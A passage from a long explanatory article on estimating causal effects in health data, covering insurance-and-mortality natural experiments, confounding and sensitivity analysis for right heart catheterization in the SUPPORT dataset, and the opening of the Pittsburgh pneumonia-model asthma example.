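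Mortality in Massachusetts did not change significantly relative to the other states. But when the researchers excluded a comparison state that had reformed Medicaid before the study began, mortality in Massachusetts rose by 0.38 percentage points a year relative to the rest (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.64), because it stayed flat there while falling elsewhere. Insurance is unlikely to have increased deaths among ICU patients, so the second result mainly shows how much the method depends on the choice of comparison states.

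WBUR (2013) quotes a press release suggesting that earlier studies linked lack of insurance to higher mortality because being uninsured often coincides with unemployment and poverty. Lack of insurance would then be a marker of risk, and insuring people would not lower their mortality. The ICU result is weak evidence for this because the reform changed the insurance of few patients. In the Pennsylvania cohort, mortality was about 1.1 percentage points higher for uninsured patients than for privately insured ones. Even if lack of insurance caused the whole gap, insuring another 4.2% of ICU patients would lower overall mortality by only 0.042 × 1.1, or about 0.05 points. The margin of error in the second analysis was about 0.26 points a year, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

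The results were different for deaths among all adults. *Changes in mortality after Massachusetts health care reform* (Sommers, Long and Baicker, 2014) compared Massachusetts counties with similar counties in other states. Domino, who reviewed the study, reports a relative fall of 2.9% in deaths from all causes and 4.5% in deaths from causes that health care can treat. This comparison also depends on the choice of counties, but it includes people whose illness never became critical because a doctor treated it early. An ICU database excludes these people, so it cannot show this benefit of insurance.

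### Emergency patients just before and after age 65

Most Americans become eligible for Medicare at the start of the month in which they turn 65, and few people's health or wealth changes much in those weeks. In *Does Medicare Save Lives?*, Card, Dobkin and Maestas (2009) therefore compared patients who entered Californian hospitals just before and just after their 65th birthdays.

Medicare also affects who goes to hospital, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Total admissions jumped by 7% at 65. Many of the extra patients had probably put off a planned operation and were less ill than the others, so average mortality could have fallen even if Medicare saved no lives.

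Card and colleagues therefore looked for illnesses for which people cannot put off going to hospital. If patients come in on whatever day they fall ill, two-sevenths of admissions should be at weekends. They kept only emergency diagnoses with about that share of weekend admissions, including many heart attacks, strokes and cases of respiratory failure. This left 425,315 admissions of people aged 60 to 70 between 1992 and 2002. The number of these admissions rose by 0.6% at age 65, which is well within what chance could produce. Neither the patients' Charlson scores nor the risk of death predicted from their diagnoses and demographics changed significantly.

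The researchers then estimated the equation

y = f(age) + β·Post65 + ε

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, f is a smooth curve, and Post65 is 1 for patients who have turned 65. The coefficient β is the jump in mortality at 65. The term ε contains income, frailty and every other unrecorded factor, which distort β only if they also jump at 65. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Card and colleagues found no sudden drop in employment at exactly 65, which suggests that retirement does not distort β.

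| Period after admission | Mortality at age 64 | Change at 65, in percentage points (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.1% | −1.0 (−1.4 to −0.6) |
| 28 days | 9.8% | −0.9 (−1.5 to −0.3) |
| 1 year | 23.0% | −0.7 (−1.5 to 0.1) |

Deaths within a week fell by about a fifth. Other ways of fitting the curve gave a drop of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points. The one-year result is less certain, partly because many more patients die over a year for reasons unrelated to their hospital treatment.

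Most of this drop must come from patients who already had insurance, mostly private insurance or Medicaid. Only 8% of the patients went from uninsured to insured at 65, and about 5% of uninsured patients just under 65 died within a week. Total mortality would therefore have fallen by only 0.4 points (0.08 × 5%) if Medicare had saved all of these newly insured patients, and by 0.2 points if it had halved their mortality.

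Card and colleagues suggest that Medicare placed fewer restrictions on treatment than many other insurers. Patients over 65 had about 4% more procedures, and heart attack patients about 9% more, but the researchers doubt that such small increases explain the whole fall in deaths. The study is good evidence that a change of insurer can affect survival in hospital, but it does not measure the harm of being uninsured.

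### The Oregon lottery

In 2008 Oregon had a limited number of places in its Medicaid programme for poor, uninsured adults, so the state drew about 30,000 names at random from a waiting list of almost 90,000. About two years later, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013), in *The Oregon Experiment*, interviewed and examined 12,229 people in the Portland area, including 6,387 who had won the lottery and 5,842 who had not.

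Winning the lottery only allowed people to apply for Medicaid. Many winners never applied and others didn't qualify, so winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by 24.1 percentage points. Baicker and colleagues compared all winners with all losers. Comparing only the winners who enrolled with the losers would have reintroduced confounding, because people who complete an application may be sicker or better organized than those who don't. To estimate the effect of gaining Medicaid, they divided the difference between winners and losers by 0.241. For example, a difference of about 0.3 percentage points in the share with high blood pressure gave an estimated effect of 1.3 points. This calculation assumes that winning affected health only through Medicaid, and the division makes the confidence interval about four times as wide.

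Medicaid had no statistically significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. It reduced depression and almost eliminated medical bills above 30% of a household's income. People with Medicaid also saw doctors more often and took more prescription drugs.

Medicaid also made participants much more likely to report a new diagnosis of diabetes. In the control group, 1.1% had received one since the lottery began, and Medicaid raised this by 3.8 percentage points (interval 1.9 to 5.7). The share with blood sugar in the diabetic range did not rise, so insurance had led doctors to diagnose more of the diabetes that already existed. This is experimental evidence that recorded diagnoses partly depend on access to care.

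### How large an effect the Oregon study could have detected

The physical health results do not prove that Medicaid fails to improve health, although commentators have sometimes treated them as proof. The study could detect only effects above a certain size, so it may have missed smaller improvements.

For the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant effect on high blood pressure, Medicaid would have had to eliminate about half of all cases. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −7.16 to 4.49 percentage points, a width of 11.65. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was 2.97 points. An 80% chance of a significant result requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.3 points here, and 16.3% of the control group had high blood pressure.

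| Measurement | Rate in control group | Estimated effect of Medicaid, in percentage points (95% interval) | Effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.3 (−7.2 to 4.5) | 8.3 points, or 51% of cases |
| High total cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.4 (−7.8 to 2.9) | 7.6 points, or 54% of cases |
| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | 5.1% | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) | 5.0 points, or 98% of cases |
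| Positive screening for depression | 30.0% | −9.2 (−16.7 to −1.6) | 10.8 points, or 36% of cases |

To show a statistically significant effect on blood sugar, Medicaid would have had to bring nearly every diabetic below the threshold within two years, which no insurance programme could do. Depression was common enough for a plausible effect to reach significance, though the study could still have missed one by chance.

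Baicker and colleagues make a similar argument using average glycated haemoglobin. In trials, diabetes tablets lower it by about one percentage point. Medicaid raised the share of people taking diabetes medication by 5.4 percentage points, so the average across the whole group should have fallen by about 0.05 percentage points. The standard error of the estimate was also about 0.05. With a true effect that small, a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in six.

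The study does rule out some large benefits of Medicaid for cardiovascular health within two years. Baicker and colleagues combined age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other factors into a predicted ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Their confidence interval excludes a reduction in this risk of more than about 20% among all participants, and of more than 10% among those already diagnosed with a condition such as diabetes or high blood pressure.

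The lottery was even less informative about deaths. The Bulwark's *One Big Deadly Bill* reprints a letter from the economists Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer, who point out that only about 70 of the 9,000 new Medicaid enrollees died. Suppose an ideal trial gave Medicaid to everyone in one group of 9,000 people and to nobody in another group of the same size. If 70 deaths were expected in the uninsured group, Medicaid would have to prevent about 40% of deaths for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The actual lottery had less power because most winners did not gain coverage.

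### Letters from the tax authority

Measuring an effect on deaths requires a very large experiment. The US tax authority ran one because it could not afford to write to all of the roughly 4.5 million households that had paid a penalty for lacking insurance. It chose 3.9 million of them at random and sent them letters explaining how to get coverage. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) used tax and death records to follow the households that did and did not get a letter.

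The letters slightly increased insurance coverage. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, mortality over the next two years was about 0.06 percentage points lower in the group that got letters, a statistically significant difference equal to one fewer death for every 1,648 people. The researchers found no clear effect on deaths among younger adults, few of whom die in any two-year period.

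This study has the strongest design of any here for measuring the effect on deaths, because chance alone decided who got a letter. But it is better evidence that insurance prevents some deaths in middle age than of how many it prevents. Most recipients did nothing, so the few who gained coverage must account for the whole difference in deaths. The implied benefit for each of them is very large, with a wide margin of error. People who respond to a letter about insurance may also be those who most need it.

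### Medicaid expansion and deaths

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 allowed states to offer Medicaid to all adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level. Some states expanded Medicaid early, some later and some not at all. Miller, Johnson and Wherry, in *Medicaid and Mortality*, used these differences to study low-income adults aged 55 to 64, and found that expansion lowered annual mortality by 0.132 percentage points, a relative fall of 9.4%.

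Wyse and Meyer (2025), in *Saved by Medicaid*, used a much larger dataset, linking the 2010 census to tax records to follow 37 million low-income adults, including younger ones. They published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a method after seeing the results. Expansion raised Medicaid enrolment by 12 percentage points and lowered mortality in the whole group by 2.5%. If all the benefit went to new enrollees, their mortality fell by 2.5%/0.12, or about 21%.

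In an earlier version of the paper, Wyse and Meyer (2023) gave an interval of 0.43% to 4.4% for the 2.5% reduction. Dividing by 0.12 gives roughly 4% to 37% for new enrollees. A benefit is likely, but it could be modest or very large. The 21% estimate would also be too high if expansion helped people who did not enrol, for example by keeping a local hospital open.

This method has the same weakness as the Massachusetts studies. States chose whether to expand, and an unrecorded change in the expanding states, such as a different course of the opioid epidemic, could have affected deaths at the same time. But the result agrees with that of the tax letters, which did not depend on where people lived, so state trends are less likely to explain all of it.

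*Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality among Medicare Beneficiaries* examines people who lost help instead of gaining it. People who have both Medicare and Medicaid get a subsidy for prescription drugs. If they lose Medicaid, how long they keep the subsidy depends on the month of the loss. The paper compares 969,606 people who lost Medicaid in the first half of the year with 920,158 who lost it in the second half. Over the next 17 months, the first group had the subsidy for an average of 13.6 months and the second for 15.3 months. In the first group, 78.3 of every 1,000 people died, compared with 75.3 in the second, a difference of 3.0 (interval 2.1 to 3.9). The month of the loss was not random, but it was less closely tied to health than the loss itself.

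### Why the studies give different answers

The studies disagree partly because their participants had different risks of death. In Card and colleagues' sample, one patient in twenty died within a week, so a modest improvement in care could save many lives. Healthy people have much less to gain in the short term. Card and colleagues calculate that, because only about 1.5% of 65-year-olds die each year, even a trial with 100,000 people of that age in each group would find a significant effect only if annual mortality fell by at least 7%. Their most cautious estimate of the fall in 28-day mortality among all Californian hospital patients was 0.13 percentage points, about a tenth of the figure for the emergency group.

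The studies also differ in what insurance could change. US hospitals treat emergencies whether or not a patient can pay, and by the time a patient reaches the ICU, much of the damage from missed care has already occurred. Medicaid coverage that began two years earlier could pay for insulin or a cancer test. Depression can improve within months, but lower blood pressure may take years to prevent a stroke, and participants in Oregon who gained coverage had it for an average of only 17 months. In the Medicaid expansion study, the fall in mortality grew over time, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults*.

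The results are therefore more consistent than the headlines suggest. None of the null results rules out a moderate fall in deaths, and the two largest studies found one. But lack of insurance is only a small part of why poor people die younger. Wyse and Meyer estimate that it accounts for 5% to 20% of the difference in mortality between high- and low-income Americans, with the rest due to other causes, such as smoking, work and housing.

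### What an insurance coefficient means in a prediction model

The association between insurance and mortality can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. In *The Association between Health Insurance and All-Cause, Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer*, people with public insurance had higher mortality than people with none, although Wyse and Meyer estimate that gaining Medicaid prevents deaths. Both findings can be right, because illness helps people qualify for public insurance. A model trained on the first study's data would treat public insurance as a risk factor for death.

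In hospital data, the coefficient for lack of insurance usually has the expected sign, but it combines the effect of being uninsured with the effects of other factors that are more common among uninsured patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 insured patients and 1,000 uninsured patients with the same recorded characteristics, and 8% of the insured and 10% of the uninsured die. A model gives lack of insurance a coefficient of 2 percentage points. Suppose being uninsured on arrival causes only 0.5 of those points, because uninsured patients get less treatment, and poverty and late arrival cause the other 1.5.

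If the hospital enrolled every uninsured patient in Medicaid on arrival and updated their insurance status in the model, the forecast would fall from 180 deaths to 160, but the true number would fall only to 175. An administrator relying on the model would expect enrolment to save four times as many lives as it did.

None of the natural experiments gives a figure that could replace the 2 points. The age-65 study estimates the effect of switching to Medicare near the time of admission, mostly among people who already had insurance. The expansion studies estimate the effect of years of coverage, including its effect on who becomes ill enough to need a hospital. For the man who lost his job and skipped two years of check-ups, getting coverage near admission would be a different intervention from having it throughout those two years.

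The coefficient can also become a poor predictor when insurance rules change. After the 1,000 patients enrol, the insured group includes many people who are still poor and still arrive late, and the model underestimates their risk. The patients who remain uninsured may also differ from the earlier uninsured group. *Inpatient Trauma Mortality after Implementation of the Affordable Care Act in Illinois* reports no significant fall in overall trauma mortality after the state's expansion, but disproportionately high mortality among injured patients who were still uninsured. A hospital that uses insurance as an input should recheck calibration within each payer category after a reform.

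Even without a reform, an insurance category can mean something different once a patient turns 65. In Card and colleagues' emergency sample, 24% of patients had Medicare as their main insurer just before 65, many of them because of a disability, and about 71% had it just after. A model that learned one Medicare coefficient from younger patients would raise a healthy man's predicted risk in the month he turned 65, even though his actual risk in an emergency had probably fallen. Allowing the coefficient to differ above and below 65 would fix most of that error.

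## One intensive care dataset checked against randomized trials

Most features in a clinical dataset have no lottery or birthday rule to reveal their causal effect. For a few treatments, however, researchers have both detailed hospital records and randomized trials, so they can check how well adjusting for recorded differences worked. One is right heart catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube through a vein into the heart to measure blood pressure there and in the large vessels of the lungs. Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010), in *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits*, recount that the procedure was introduced in 1970 and became standard in intensive care before anyone had tested it in clinical studies.

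The records come from SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, which followed seriously ill adults at five US teaching hospitals between 1989 and 1994. Of its 5,735 ICU patients, 2,184 had a catheter within the first 24 hours. The variable list from Vanderbilt University Medical Center is unusually detailed and includes income, years of education, insurance, comorbidities, an APACHE score, vital signs, laboratory results and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order on the first day. MIMIC-IV, the database that most ICU models use, has no field for income or education, so adjustment has a better chance of working in SUPPORT.

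### More deaths among patients with catheters

Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996), in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care*, used the recorded data to estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability of getting a catheter. They then matched catheterized patients with uncatheterized patients who had similar scores. In the matched groups, the odds ratio for death within 30 days was 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.49), so the catheter appeared to be harmful. Catheterized patients also spent a mean of 14.8 days in the ICU, compared with 13.0 for uncatheterized patients, and their hospital stays cost an average of $49,300, compared with $35,700. Regression models gave similar results.

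Matching on a propensity score cannot balance a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient, and this may have affected one of the study's findings. The relative risk of death after catheterization was highest among patients with the best predicted chance of surviving two months. The catheter may do the most harm to patients who need it least, but doctors may also have chosen it for some of these patients because they noticed a danger that the recorded data didn't include.

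Connors and colleagues found no hospital or group of patients in which the catheter was associated with better outcomes. They argued that this result justified reconsidering a randomized trial.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

The frailty calculation for the Pennsylvania study was a simple sensitivity analysis. Lin, Psaty and Kronmal (1998), in *Assessing the sensitivity of regression results to unmeasured confounders in observational studies*, describe a more general method. The analyst assumes how common the factor is among treated and untreated patients and how much it affects the outcome, then corrects the published estimate with simple algebra. For a yes-or-no factor that multiplies the risk of death by g, the calculation is

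apparent risk ratio = true risk ratio × [1 + (g − 1)p₁] / [1 + (g − 1)p₀]

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of treated and untreated patients who have the factor.

About a third of the SUPPORT patients died within 30 days. At that death rate, an odds ratio of 1.24 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.15. Suppose the catheter has no effect, but a hidden factor doubles the risk of death and is present in 50% of catheterized patients and 30% of the others. The apparent risk ratio would then be 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15, so the hidden factor would account for the whole association.

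The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, reduces this calculation to one number. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the recorded variables, to explain an association completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The formula gives about 1.6 for 1.15 and about 1.2 for the lower end of the confidence interval. It assumes the factor is distributed in the way that biases the estimate most, so a real factor with risk ratios of 1.6 would usually explain only part of the association.

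These numbers are much less reassuring than the one in the original study, where Connors and colleagues calculated that a missing variable would have to raise both the risk of death and the chance of catheterization sixfold to make a beneficial catheter look harmful. It takes more confounding to make a beneficial catheter look harmful than a useless one, and the amount also depends on how common the confounder is and how large the benefit is. The study is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than for harm. Vanderbilt's documentation is more cautious than the sixfold figure, saying that a hidden confounder would have to be "somewhat strong" to explain the results away.

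### What happens when an analyst leaves out a recorded variable

Someone still has to judge whether a strong enough factor is likely to exist. Hosman and colleagues proposed removing the recorded variables one at a time and using how much the estimate changes as a guide.

They studied length of stay in hospital, counting stays that ended in death because their question was about cost. They used the logarithm of length of stay, since a few patients stay very long. With 19 variables in the model, the coefficient for the catheter was 0.112, which means stays about 12% longer (interval 6% to 18%). Their formula for the bias from omitting a variable is

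bias = SE × t × ρ

This is the earlier omitted-variable formula, rewritten in quantities that regression software reports. SE is the standard error of the catheter's coefficient in the model without the variable. The t-statistic, from a regression that predicts catheterization from all the recorded variables, measures how strongly the variable is associated with the treatment. The last term, ρ, is the correlation between the variable and the outcome after allowing for everything else in the model. Its square is the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in length of stay that the variable would account for.

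DNR status illustrates the formula. Patients with DNR orders were less likely to get a catheter, which gives DNR status a t-statistic of 6.5 in absolute value, and it accounts for 3.3% of the otherwise unexplained variation. The standard error without it is 0.0264, so the bias from omitting it should be 0.0264 × 6.5 × √0.033, or 0.031. When Hosman and colleagues removed DNR status from the model, the coefficient rose by 0.031, from 0.112 to 0.143. A researcher without data on DNR status would have concluded that catheters lengthened stays by 15% instead of 12%.

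| Variable left out | Link with catheterization (t) | Share of unexplained variation (ρ²) | Bias in the catheter's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNR order | 6.5 | 3.3% | 0.031 |
| Oxygen ratio | 15.4 | 0.07% | 0.010 |
| Bleeding in the upper gut | 0.7 | 0.1% | Less than 0.001 |
| Income | 6.8 (pooled over income bands) | 0.3% | At most about 0.017 |

The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. It was much more strongly linked to catheterization than do-not-resuscitate status was, but leaving it out caused a third as much bias because it added little to the prediction of length of stay.

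Income needs an extra step because it has several levels. The formula alone gives 0.026 × 6.8 × √0.003, or about 0.010. But 6.8 is the square root of an F-statistic, which averages the link with catheterization over the income bands. Hosman and colleagues show that this figure has to be multiplied by about the square root of one less than the number of levels. With four income bands, that is √3, which raises the result to 0.017. This is an upper limit, because the income differences that best predict catheterization may not be the ones that best predict length of stay.

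Leaving out income would therefore have changed the estimated 12% by less than 2 percentage points. This is mildly encouraging for researchers whose data lack income, but it applies to one treatment and one outcome. The model also kept diagnoses and measures of severity, which may capture part of the effect of poverty. Leaving out income could bias a study of insurance and death much more, because income is a more direct alternative explanation for that link.

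A single coefficient can also be misleading when no variable is missing. Hosman and colleagues allowed the catheter's effect to differ by DNR status, and found that the catheter was associated with stays about 16% longer among patients without a DNR order and 24% shorter among those with one. Deaths may partly explain the shorter stays.

### Benchmarking against recorded variables

Hosman and colleagues next assume that an unrecorded variable could be as strongly tied to the treatment as a recorded one, which they call benchmarking. Their benchmarks were variables that an automatic selection procedure had dropped from the model. The strongest was insurance class, with a t of 12.2, so it was closely related to who got a catheter, even among patients with similar recorded illness. The procedure dropped it because it added little to the prediction of length of stay. A method that selects good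 predictors of the outcome can therefore discard a variable with a strong link to treatment.

Suppose the hidden variable has a t of at most 12.2 and accounts for at most 10% of the unexplained variation. The widest range of results is then

0.112 ± (12.2 × √0.10 + 1.96 × √0.90) × 0.026

or about −0.04 to 0.26. This range includes zero, so such a variable could remove the evidence that catheters lengthen stays. If it accounted for only 1% of the variation, the range would be 0.03 to 0.20 and the finding would survive. The 10% limit is generous, since all the variables in the model together account for about that much. With no limit at all, the range would be −0.21 to 0.43, which is too wide to be useful.

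Benchmarking makes concern about a hidden confounder more specific, but it relies on that confounder being similar to the recorded variables. Hosman and colleagues say that benchmarks from some demographic variables could reasonably predict the strength of others, and suggest using outside data for variables of a different kind. A doctor's impression of a patient is unlike insurance or weight because it can directly determine who gets a catheter, so its link with treatment could be stronger than any benchmark. The benchmarks also depend on the method of adjustment. The figure for insurance class fell from 12.2 to 8.6 when Hosman and colleagues grouped patients by propensity score instead of relying on regression alone.

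### Using laboratory results as proxies for severity

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an estimate could be without changing it. Proximal causal inference tries to correct the estimate, using two sets of proxies for the hidden confounder. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach and applies it to SUPPORT.

An invented example shows the advantage of using two proxies instead of one. The hidden confounder is severe illness, its proxies are low blood oxygen and acidic blood, and the catheter has no effect on survival.

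| Group | Severely ill (not recorded) | Acidic blood | Average days survived, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catheter, normal oxygen | 20% | 20% | 23 |
| No catheter, low oxygen | 40% | 30% | 21 |
| Catheter, normal oxygen | 50% | 35% | 20 |
| Catheter, low oxygen | 70% | 45% | 18 |

Among patients with the same oxygen level, those with a catheter survive 3 fewer days, so the catheter looks harmful. Among patients with the same catheter status, those with low oxygen are 10 percentage points more likely to have acidic blood and survive 2 fewer days. In this example low oxygen has no effect of its own on acidity or survival, so both differences must come from severity. Each 10-point increase in the share of patients with acidic blood therefore corresponds to 2 days of lost survival. Acidic blood is 15 points more common in the catheter groups, so severity accounts for the entire 3-day loss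 and the estimated effect of the catheter is zero.

Comparing patients with equally acidic blood would not have worked as well. In the example, 40% of severely ill patients have normal acidity, so some of the difference in severity would remain.

The general method starts from two equations. Let A be the treatment, Y the outcome, U the hidden confounder and X the ordinary recorded variables. Z is a proxy on the treatment side, such as low oxygen, and W is a proxy on the outcome side, such as acidic blood.

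E(Y | A, Z, X, U) = β₀ + βₐA + βᵤU + βₓX

E(W | A, Z, X, U) = η₀ + ηᵤU + ηₓX

Here E means the average, and βₐ is the effect of the treatment. Z appears on the right of neither equation, and A does not appear on the right of the second. Nobody knows U, but its expected value given A, Z and X enters both equations, so the expected value of W can take its place. That leaves two regressions:

1. Predict W from A, Z and X.
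2. Predict Y from A, X and the predicted value of W. The coefficient of A estimates βₐ.

Without Z, the predicted value of W would be a combination of A and X, so the second regression could not separate it from the treatment.

The following assumptions replace the usual one that the data contain every confounder. Z must not affect the outcome except through the treatment, and neither the treatment nor Z may affect W. Both proxies must be related to U and vary enough to reflect it. For example, if U has five categories, each proxy needs at least five. The recorded variables and U together must account for all the confounding. The equations above also assume straight-line relationships, though more flexible versions exist.

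### Why the corrected estimates disagree

In SUPPORT, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues considered ten laboratory results from the first 24 hours in the ICU. Four were strongly linked to both catheter use and survival. They used the oxygen ratio and blood carbon dioxide as Z, and blood acidity (pH) and haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as W. The outcome was the number of days survived, up to 30. Ordinary regression estimated that a catheter shortened survival by 1.25 days (standard error 0.28), and the proximal method estimated 1.80 days (standard error 0.43).

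The larger estimate of harm is surprising, because if doctors gave catheters to patients who were sicker than the data show, removing the confounding should make the catheter look less harmful. It implies that the catheterized patients had some hidden advantage. Doctors may have withheld the catheter from patients they expected to die regardless, and DNR orders would record only part of that judgment. But the evidence for hidden confounding was weak. The coefficient for predicted pH, which should be zero if there is no hidden confounding, was 1.92 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

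The choice of proxies is a more serious problem. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues sorted the four test results by how strongly they were associated with the treatment and the outcome, not by medical reasoning about what affects what. Carbon dioxide makes blood more acidic, so a Z variable directly affects a W variable, which violates the method's assumptions. Very low blood oxygen can also kill a patient directly. The catheter and the blood tests both date from the first 24 hours, so some tests may have followed the catheter and reflected fluids or drugs that doctors gave because of its readings.

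Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, used the same four proxies with three estimators and found losses of 1.66 to 1.80 days, compared with 1.17 for a standard method. They take the agreement among the three estimates as support for their modelling assumptions. It suggests that the exact form of the equations matters little, but it cannot show that the proxies are valid, because invalid proxies would affect all three estimates. Cui and colleagues stress that researchers must choose proxies using reliable knowledge of the subject.

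Another analysis with these proxies moved the estimate in the opposite direction. Li, Linderman and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-based proximal causal inference for right-censored time-to-event data*, followed patients for up to 180 days and estimated the extra deaths per person-year of follow-up. They estimated 0.34 with the proximal method (interval 0.16 to 0.52) and 0.37 with ordinary adjustment for all the variables (0.19 to 0.55). They had expected a decrease because they thought unrecorded severity exaggerated the harm, but the change of 0.03 is much smaller than the width of either interval.

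The two analyses also make different assumptions about time. The survival model treats the extra risk as constant over 180 days. At 0.34 extra deaths per person-year, a catheter would shorten the average patient's survival in the first 30 days by only about a third of a day, far less than 1.80 days or even the 1.25 days from ordinary regression. If most of the harm or confounding occurs early, assuming a constant rate will spread it over months in which little happens. Li and colleagues' own results depend on the length of follow-up. Compared with a standard weighting method, their proximal method gave a lower relative risk of death at 30 days (1.05 vs. 1.18) and a higher one at 180 days (1.17 vs. 1.12).

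The SUPPORT data therefore do not settle whether hidden confounding made the catheter look better or worse than it was.

### Methods that allow some invalid proxies

Two newer methods try to reduce the dependence on perfect proxies. One, from *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025), assumes only that at least a chosen number of the treatment-side proxies are valid, without specifying which ones. It relies on patterns in the data that would give the right answer whichever proxies were valid. In a simulation with one valid and one invalid proxy, its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect 96% of the time, compared with only 45% for an older method that relied on the invalid proxy.

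Yu and colleagues applied this to SUPPORT with eight laboratory results as candidates for Z, and required at least two, four, six or all eight to be valid. Their preferred estimator, which tolerates several kinds of modelling error, gave a loss of 1.20 to 1.41 days. This is closer to the standard estimate of 1.17 than to the 1.66 to 1.80 of the earlier proximal analyses. Most of the extra harm estimated in those analyses may therefore have come from assuming that the oxygen ratio and carbon dioxide were valid. The new estimates cannot confirm this, because they still require pH and haematocrit to be valid on the outcome side, and their intervals are wide enough to include both sets of earlier results.

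Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023), in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*, allow some treatment-side and outcome-side proxies to be invalid, provided that more than half on each side are valid. In the invented example, low oxygen implied that 10 points of acidic blood correspond to 2 lost days. With ten treatment-side proxies, an analyst could calculate ten such rates. If seven give 2 days and three give other answers, those three probably affect survival in some way of their own, and the analyst can treat them as ordinary recorded variables. The method repeats this for each outcome-side proxy and takes the median of the resulting treatment effects.

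In simulations with 2,500 patients and three invalid proxies out of ten, the confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time, while those from a method that assumed all ten were valid almost never did. When five of the ten were invalid, the intervals were about 30 times as wide. A majority rule is also riskier with real laboratory results than in a simulation, because most of them could be invalid for the same reason. If low oxygen, high potassium and severe anaemia can all contribute to death directly, most of the proxies could lead to the same wrong estimate.

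### What the randomized trials found

Hosman and colleagues list five randomized trials of the catheter from 2002 to 2005 and describe their results as "largely consistent" with the disappointing results of the earlier observational studies. This is fair with regard to benefit, since none of the trials showed that the catheter saved lives. But none showed a clear increase in deaths either, so the trials did not confirm the harm Connors and colleagues reported.

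If the catheter had no effect on survival in SUPPORT, the correct estimate would be zero days lost. Ordinary adjustment for about 70 variables gave a loss of about 1.2 days, with an interval that excluded zero. The first proximal analyses gave estimates further from zero, and the method that allows invalid proxies gave roughly the same estimate as ordinary adjustment. Assuming the catheter had no effect, neither adjusting for many variables nor using the newer methods removed the confounding.

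The trials cannot establish that reading because, like the Oregon lottery, they may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. If a third of patients die without a catheter and the catheter raises that risk by 15%, as in SUPPORT, a trial with 1,000 patients would have just over a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 3,000 patients.

The trials also enrolled different patients from SUPPORT. One trial enrolled high-risk surgical patients, another people with shock or acute respiratory distress, and another people with heart failure, while SUPPORT covered nine categories of disease. Doctors may also be unwilling to randomize a patient who they are sure needs a catheter. Such patients would be missing from the trials but present in SUPPORT, where they are a likely source of confounding.

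The treatments being compared may not match either. SUPPORT analysts compared patients who had a catheter on the first day with patients who did not, some of whom may have had one later. In a trial, some patients assigned to no catheter may get one anyway, which makes the groups more alike and any effect harder to detect. A catheter only takes measurements, so its effect depends on how doctors use the readings, which may have changed in the decade or so between SUPPORT and the trials.

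A mortality model trained on SUPPORT could reasonably use catheterization as a warning sign, just as other models use dialysis. But if doctors respond to the trials by using the catheter only for their most unstable patients, catheterization will indicate a higher risk than it did in the training data.

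## Pneumonia models whose learned rules can be read

The SUPPORT data recorded who had a catheter, so analysts knew which treatment to study. Many prediction datasets leave treatment out, so a model can attribute the benefits of good care to whatever characteristic led patients to get it. A well-known example comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh to decide which pneumonia patients needed to be hospitalized.

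### How the project found that asthma lowers risk

In 1994 hospital treatment for pneumonia cost about $7,500 per patient and home treatment at most about $420, according to figures that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) cite in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. The researchers wanted a model to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home.

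In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods using records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 US hospitals. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The 46 features included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings.

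One of the methods produced if-then rules, such as one in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) that classifies patients as low risk if they are under 23 and their blood oxygen is above a certain level. The researchers set a higher penalty for classifying a patient who died as low risk than for the opposite error. When the penalty was 30 times as high, the rules classified 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of them (1%) died. The project's doctors had wanted an error rate of about 1%, so the rules looked safe by this measure.

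On one of the project's datasets, however, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports this rule, which does not appear in the 1995 and 1997 papers. Caruana, who had worked on the project as a graduate student, and his colleagues trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients and found the same pattern.

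### Why the project did not use its neural network

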